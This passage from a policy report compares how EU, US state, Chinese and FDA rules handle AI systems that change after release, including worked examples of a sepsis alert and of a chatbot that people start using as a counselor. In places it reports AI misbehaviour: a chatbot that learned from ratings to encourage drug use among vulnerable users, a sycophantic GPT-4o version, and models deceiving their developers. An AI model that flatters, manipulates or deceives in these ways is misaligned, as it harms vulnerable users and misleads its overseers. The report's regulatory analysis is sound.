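The approach can still work if one company both develops the chatbot and runs the service, because that company is also the deployer. It then depends on whether the company can be responsible for a use it never chose. A rule could give the company a deployer's duties for any use it knows, or should know, is common. OpenAI's figures on users in crisis, described earlier, make it hard to argue that a company can't know. The duties might include having specialists review the chatbot's responses, as OpenAI has done, and checking how frequent users fare over time.

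### Rules for whole companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of its models or their uses. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare this to banking. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a maker's later actions seldom make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous. But they supervise banks because a bank's later mistakes can make a sound financial product risky overnight. An adaptive chatbot is more like the financial product because its developer's later actions can also make it riskier.

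This approach also removes the need to define what counts as a new model. If every Cursor update counted, the company might have to file several reports a day, but if none did, it could change the product completely without filing any. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found, and report important decisions in between. A similar idea is a self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules have the force of law. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering one for AI. Its rules would bind all developers of the most advanced systems, and members could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court.

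A large company could not escape such rules by calling its chatbot a general assistant, and a regulator could require it to report how many people use the chatbot for counseling. But Ball and Ramakrishnan were concerned with other dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the regulator would have to add emotional dependence to the dangers the rules cover.

The spending threshold is a more serious problem. A small firm could build a companion app on someone else's model for a few million dollars and attract users who are lonelier than ChatGPT's. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to less advanced models, and they have no good answer to this. The capabilities needed for counseling have already spread to small models, including the one that learned to encourage simulated drug users.

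### Categories that change with the system

*Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) proposes classifying a system by how it currently works and reclassifying it when that changes. Regulators would measure how much authority the system has over decisions, how independently it operates, and how responsibility for its actions is divided. Crossing a threshold on any of these scales would bring stricter oversight. The paper compares this to lending, where banks score borrowers continuously and move the cutoff for a loan as the economy changes.

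A hospital could introduce a diagnostic tool as an adviser and record how often doctors overrule it. If that rate fell from 20% to 2%, the tool would be making most of the decisions in practice, and the hospital could add independent checks. But the rate might also fall because the tool had improved, so the hospital would have to check a sample of cases to find out why it fell.

Engin and Hand acknowledge that nobody has yet validated measures for their three scales, and that categories that change too often would leave companies unsure of their duties. They answer that companies could still rely on a known process for changing the thresholds. That may satisfy a large company with a legal department, but a small one might prefer a fixed rule.

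The counselor example shows a gap in the scheme. Engin and Hand give a consumer chatbot low scores on every scale and minimal oversight. Those scores wouldn't rise if people started using it as a counselor, because it would still only answer messages and have no formal power to decide anything. The scores don't measure how much weight users give its answers, which is what would change. A hospital can log each time a doctor overrules a tool, but no one records whether a chatbot user stopped taking a medicine after a conversation.

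Engin and Hand suggest monitoring how far users rely on a system, and a regulator could base a threshold on that. The regulator might count people who discuss serious personal distress with a chatbot on most days of a month. If the threshold were 1% of users, a service with 500 million users could have almost five million such people without crossing it. If it were 100,000 people, a companion app with 50,000 users could never cross it, even if all of them depended on it. The rule would therefore need both a share and a number, with either enough to trigger it. It would also have to require every company to do the counting, despite some loss of user privacy, because a company that didn't count would never find that it had crossed the threshold.

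For a chatbot that a company runs, these approaches can cover some of each other's gaps. A company-wide rule can require the counting, and a threshold based on actual use can trigger a deployer's duties for small and large companies alike. None of this protects a person who downloads an open-weight model and confides in it on a home computer. No deployer trains staff or handles complaints, and no company sees the conversations. The only protection is whatever the developer built in before publishing the weights, such as training the model to suggest human help, and anyone who modifies the model can remove it.

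## What does the law require when an approved system changes?

Approval covers one version of a product for one stated use. Under similar rules in the European Union and the United States, a maker can describe certain changes in advance and later make them without a new approval. This is a compromise between requiring approval for every version, which would mean 52 approvals a year for a maker that retrains its model weekly, and ignoring updates, which might soon leave the version in use with little in common with the approved one. The approach works fairly well for changes to software but helps much less when the software stays the same and the people using it change.

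### Which European rules apply in December 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices, but most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or help diagnose disease. Most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because delays in technical standards and national supervision had made compliance harder than expected. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the new dates, and according to the National Law Review, medical devices are among the last products the rules will cover.

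| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Bans on systems that make sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent | December 2, 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit | December 2, 2027 |
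| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The provisions on feedback loops, modifications and post-market monitoring concern high-risk systems, so they will take effect in practice only from the last two dates. Until then, a hospital's diagnostic software has to meet the EU's older medical device law, which already requires makers to monitor their products.

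In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". The law firm Steptoe also finds that the amendments keep the Act's core requirements. A company preparing for 2028 therefore still has to plan for most of the original duties.

The high-risk rules will generally not apply to systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments clarified this grace period. The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", and whether a change counts as one depends on what the maker planned at the first assessment under the Act. Older systems have had no such assessment, so it is unclear how the test would apply to a model retrained every month since 2025.

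### How the AI Act treats systems that keep learning

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means the Act also covers systems that never change. The Act's preamble describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. This report has used "adaptive" more broadly, to include changes to a system's memory, instructions and tools.

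Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. In predictive policing, for example, patrols sent by the software produce the records used to train its next version.

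The wording fits other loops less well. When a readmission model's warning leads to care that keeps the patient well, the next version is trained on a misleading record, but the original output was not biased in the ordinary sense. Retraining a model by hand twice a year can produce the same loop, but it is unclear whether such a model "continues to learn", because the preamble refers to systems "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

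Articles 3 and 43 together determine when a provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) must have a changed high-risk system assessed again:

1. If the provider planned the change as part of the initial assessment, the change is not a substantial modification, and no new assessment is necessary.
2. If the provider didn't plan it, the change is a substantial modification when it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment.

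For systems that keep learning, Article 43 also requires the provider to have described the planned changes in the technical documentation. The description must cover changes to both performance and software, and explain how the system will remain compliant. Stating only that the model will improve with use would probably not be enough.

Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit, do the assessment themselves, while an independent body checks the riskier medical devices. A lender's software provider could therefore decide for itself both whether a change is substantial and whether the changed system complies.

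### Monitoring under the AI Act

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime, according to a written plan. Providers must actively collect and analyze performance data, from deployers or other sources, to check that each system still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyze how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could reveal some of the problems with groups of agents described earlier.

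Deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system's operation, tell the provider about risks and generally keep the system's logs for at least six months. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or 10 days if someone has died. For medical devices, which already have their own reporting system, this duty covers only violations of fundamental rights.

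Article 14 of the Act requires that those who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. But Article 72 mainly covers the system's performance, and a provider could satisfy it without studying users. In the Polish colonoscopy study, data on the AI tool's accuracy would not have revealed the drop in doctors' unaided detection rate.

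### Change control plans in the United States

Much medical software needs authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and its maker normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves together with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a nonbinding FDA guidance reissued in August 2025, explains what a plan should contain.

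A plan has three parts:

1. **The description of modifications** lists each planned change. It states whether software or people will carry it out, how often, and whether it will affect every device or only those at certain sites.
2. **The modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
3. **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination.

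A plan can cover retraining a model to make it more accurate if the new data come from the same patient population and the same kind of input. It can also cover a new brand of scanner that produces the same type of image, or better performance for a subgroup within the approved population. The device has to keep its intended use. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test, so a plan can't give general permission to improve the product.

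The protocol should keep test data away from the developers who train the model, and compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Comparing with the original guards against gradual decline. Suppose the original device catches 80% of cases, the plan allows a loss of up to three percentage points, and every update loses one point. If the maker compared each version only with the previous one, every update would pass, and the device would catch 70% of cases after ten updates. If the maker also compared each version with the original, the fourth update would fail because the device would then catch 76%, four points below the original.

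If a planned change causes a version to fail its tests, that version must not go into use. A maker that departs from the plan may need to submit a new application, and the FDA can seek a court order or seize the product. Makers should also use the labeling to tell users that the device has a change control plan and that updates may alter its performance. The guidance includes a question about whether makers have a plan to return devices to an earlier version, but it doesn't require such a plan.

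### A sepsis alert changes three times

Suppose a company sells software that estimates the risk of sepsis in adult hospital patients, and the FDA has cleared it with a change control plan. Of every 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis. The software alerts staff when the predicted risk is above 20%, which catches 35 of the 50 and causes 100 false alarms.

The company wants to catch more cases by lowering the threshold to 15%. Tests on stored records show that the alert would catch 40 cases but cause 180 false alarms. The plan allows thresholds between 15% and 25%, as long as the alert catches at least 35 cases and causes no more than 150 false alarms. A threshold of 15% fails because it would cause too many false alarms. A threshold of 17% would pass if it caught 38 cases with 140 false alarms.

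Tests on a database can't show whether nurses will start ignoring an alert that goes off more often. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers whether such tests are enough or whether people need to try the changed device. A careful maker would plan a trial on a few wards and might count how many alerts the staff answer.

Under the AI Act, the company would have to check whether it had planned the new threshold. Article 43's special rule covers only systems that keep learning, so it wouldn't apply to a threshold moved by hand. But the general definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes of any kind. If the company hadn't planned the change, it would have to decide whether the extra false alarms affected the alert's compliance, for example with the accuracy requirements.

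A year later, the company retrains the model on new records from the same hospitals. The FDA designed these plans for this kind of change. One example in the guidance is an alarm for unstable patients in intensive care, which its maker retrains to reduce false alarms. The maker needs no new application if the retrained alarm still catches nearly as many cases as the original and the plan's other conditions are met.

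The records may be misleading, though, because cases of sepsis that doctors prevented after an alert count as false alarms, as in the earlier hospital examples. Test data from the same hospitals will contain the same error, so the retrained model may pass its tests. Under the guidance, the maker should explain how it will keep its data relevant as clinical practice changes, but it doesn't separately have to say whether the device caused the change.

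A company that noticed the problem might not be allowed to correct it immediately. It could replace the recorded outcomes with specialists' judgments of which patients would probably have developed sepsis without treatment. But this would change the reference standard, which the company treats as the truth when it tests the model. In the guidance's example of ventilator software, a maker that used a different reference standard from the one in its plan needed a new application. The company would therefore do best to describe the correction in its original plan, along with a held-out group of patients if the hospitals agree to one.

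Article 15 of the AI Act deals with this kind of loop more explicitly, but only for systems that continue to learn. The FDA's guidance covers both automatic and manual retraining. Neither text specifies how well a remedy must work.

**A new patient group.** The company then wants to sell the alert for children. Their normal heart rates and blood pressure differ from adults', and the original approval didn't include them. In an example in the guidance, the maker of an imaging system needs a new application to use data from patients outside the intended population. Under the AI Act, selling the alert for children would change its intended purpose and require a new assessment. If the company only wanted better results for adults with cancer, whom the approval already covered, it could include the change in its plan.

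A hospital might also start using the adult version on a children's ward without telling the company. The software hasn't changed, so the company has no modification to report. The FDA mainly regulates device makers and generally leaves doctors free to use devices in ways the label doesn't mention. In Europe, the hospital would breach its duty to follow the instructions, but the company might find out only if its monitoring recorded patients' ages.

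Some hospitals build such alerts themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He would neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Such rules would suit a hospital that retrains its own model on its own patients' data, because it both develops and deploys the model.

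### How far the plans suit continuous learning

The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, but it notes their extra complexity and suggests that makers limit how far a device may change. It also allows local versions, so the sepsis alert could adapt to each hospital if the plan explained which local conditions justified the adaptation.

The plans are better suited to updates every few months than to constant ones. A maker that released a version every five hours, as Cursor can with its coding model, would have to test about 1,750 versions a year, record each result and, where necessary, inform users. Tests also become less reliable when a maker reuses the test data, because developers gradually learn which changes score well on it. A plan could still allow continuous learning within narrow limits, for example by letting a model adjust its threshold between two fixed values.

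Chatbots and other generative systems are harder to fit into such a plan. On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use them. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that under the existing quality rules, a design change triggers a new check after release, but a generative device may change continuously or lose accuracy without any distinct modification. The FDA's discussion paper suggests repeating benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for a decline in performance.

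The law firm Katten adds that a device's maker may have to monitor the foundation model (the general-purpose model on which the device runs) as well as its own model. If a medical chatbot runs on another company's model, an update to that model can change the chatbot without any action by the chatbot's maker. The maker could ask its supplier for a version that won't change, but the supplier may stop offering that version after a year or two.

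The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested this trade-off before but has been reluctant to make it, and that some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The trade-off would make sense for harms that no test before release could find, but not for faults that a tester could have caught in a week, especially if nobody has the power to require the manufacturer to monitor the system.

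By November the paper had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is for discussion and does not change policy, so existing rules on change control plans still apply.

### Laws about the conversation itself

Laws on companion chatbots are based on the relationship between a person and a system, so they apply whether or not the software has changed. New York's law, which took effect on November 5, 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Providers must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (though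 no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues.

California's SB 243, in effect since January 1, 2026, defines its scope more by what a system can do. It covers chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts some bots, such as those used only for customer service. Operators must have a published procedure for handling conversations about suicide. For users they know to be minors, they must by default provide a reminder every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue.

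The two definitions differ in how they apply to the earlier example of a general assistant that people start using as a counselor. In New York, its maker could argue that it didn't design the assistant to simulate a relationship. That defense would be weaker in California, where the assistant's capabilities matter. Neither law requires an operator to check whether a user has become more isolated over six months. An early draft of the California bill would have restricted features that reward users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, but legislators removed that restriction.

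China's rules address dependence more directly. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like interactive services. The draft barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social interaction or causing addiction. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction, and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. The draft also required a security assessment when a service underwent major changes or reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The final interim measures took effect on July 15, 2026.

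Such duties come closest to addressing the harms that develop through repeated use, but they also require a company to judge people's emotional state from private conversations. This is intrusive, and the judgments will sometimes be wrong. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot every night may be dependent on it or may be practicing a language. Comparing users' well-being before and after the rules took effect would help show whether the benefits justify the intrusion and the mistakes, though other things will have changed in the same period.

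Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain kinds of influence in any product. It prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans cover systems that have such an effect even if nobody intended it, and the harm can build up over time, according to the preamble.

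A chatbot that learned from ratings to encourage drug use among vulnerable users might fall under these bans. A regulator would have to show that the technique was "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, which would be hard if training produced it without anyone choosing it. The regulator could instead rely on the ban on exploiting vulnerability. Loneliness isn't a listed vulnerability, although it may accompany old age or disability, which are covered. The bans also require significant harm, which excludes a slight loss of social satisfaction, however many people experience it.

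### What frontier developers must do after release

Several American states regulate the developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, so continued training on users' reactions could bring a model under the law. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incidents pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

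New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. New York will require developers above the same revenue threshold to have a safety framework and to report any critical safety incident within 72 hours. Illinois has similar rules. It will also be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

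These laws would probably not have applied to most of the harms described so far. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures someone, stolen or altered model weights that lead to injury, and models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o reached hundreds of millions of people, but flattery alone falls into none of these categories. An annual audit could still help if auditors looked at how a company decides to release updates, since the same process governs updates that risk catastrophe and updates that cause lesser harm.

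### Changes that no rule catches

Rules that depend on a "substantial" or "significant" change are hard to apply to a long series of small ones. Suppose a lender's software provider makes 40 unplanned adjustments over two years, each raising the rejection rate for one group of applicants by a tenth of a percentage point. No single adjustment clearly affects compliance, but together they raise the rate by four points. The monitoring required by the AI Act might expose the trend, but the Act's definition of a substantial modification refers to "a change" and doesn't explain how to add changes up. The FDA's comparison with the original version is a good solution for performance that a maker can measure, and European authorities could ask for the same comparison in technical documentation.

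Another solution is to require reviews at fixed intervals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess their systemic risks every year, including serious negative effects on people's physical and mental well-being. A platform can't avoid the review by arguing that its feed has changed only slightly. But a yearly review is slow for a product that changes daily, so it works best alongside a rule triggered by sudden changes.

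When users adapt to a device, the resulting harm can escape review even if it is large. Suppose nurses used to check every patient for sepsis twice a shift. After two years with the alert, they check only the patients it flags. The alert still catches 70% of cases, as the company promised, but the nurses no longer find most of the other 30%. The company hasn't modified the device, and its performance data look normal. A regulator could require the company or the hospital to measure how many cases the nurses and the alert catch together, and compare that with how many the nurses caught before the alert was introduced. Under present law, whether anyone does this depends largely on the monitoring plan.

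The last gap concerns uses that no provider has declared. The AI Act classifies many systems by their intended purpose, as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The 2026 amendments do the same for safety components, the parts of a product that can make a system high-risk. The European Union explains that a system has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software sold purely for convenience doesn't qualify, even if workers come to depend on it to avoid accidents.

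Providers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but this requirement doesn't apply to a general assistant that nobody has classified as high-risk. Illinois's 2025 law against offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional has a similar problem. It fits a company that advertises an AI therapist much better than one whose letter-writing assistant users now confide in.

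The EU's new bans on abusive images use a different test. They cover systems intended to make such images, and systems without adequate safeguards for which these images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. Providers are also expected to correct misuse they observe or that others report. A law could apply the same test to counseling, giving a company duties once it was foreseeable that many people would confide in its assistant. The main difficulty is that counseling is usually not harmful in itself, so the law would have to require safeguards without banning the conversations.

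### Court rulings on product design

Injured people can sue where no regulator has acted. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed most of a mother's claims against Character Technologies to proceed. Her fourteen-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with the company's chatbots. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not establish whether the design caused the death.

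American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that this protection did not cover TikTok's own algorithmic recommendations, which had shown a ten-year-old girl a video of a deadly choking challenge. In 2025 another appeals court was more protective of Facebook's algorithm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about the addictive design of their platforms. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it gives companies a financial reason to examine how their designs affect people over time.

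American courts usually judge a product's design as it was when the product left its maker, though many states also recognize some duty to warn about dangers discovered later. It is therefore debatable how the law applies to a chatbot that was safe when a person signed up but became harmful through updates or accumulated memories. The plaintiff would have to show which version caused the harm, and the company holds most of the records.

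Europe's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, deals with this more clearly. It treats software as a product, and courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning or acquire new features. A maker can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose after release if the cause was a software update, or a missing safety update, within its control. Courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so a person who lost only a friendship would still have no claim.
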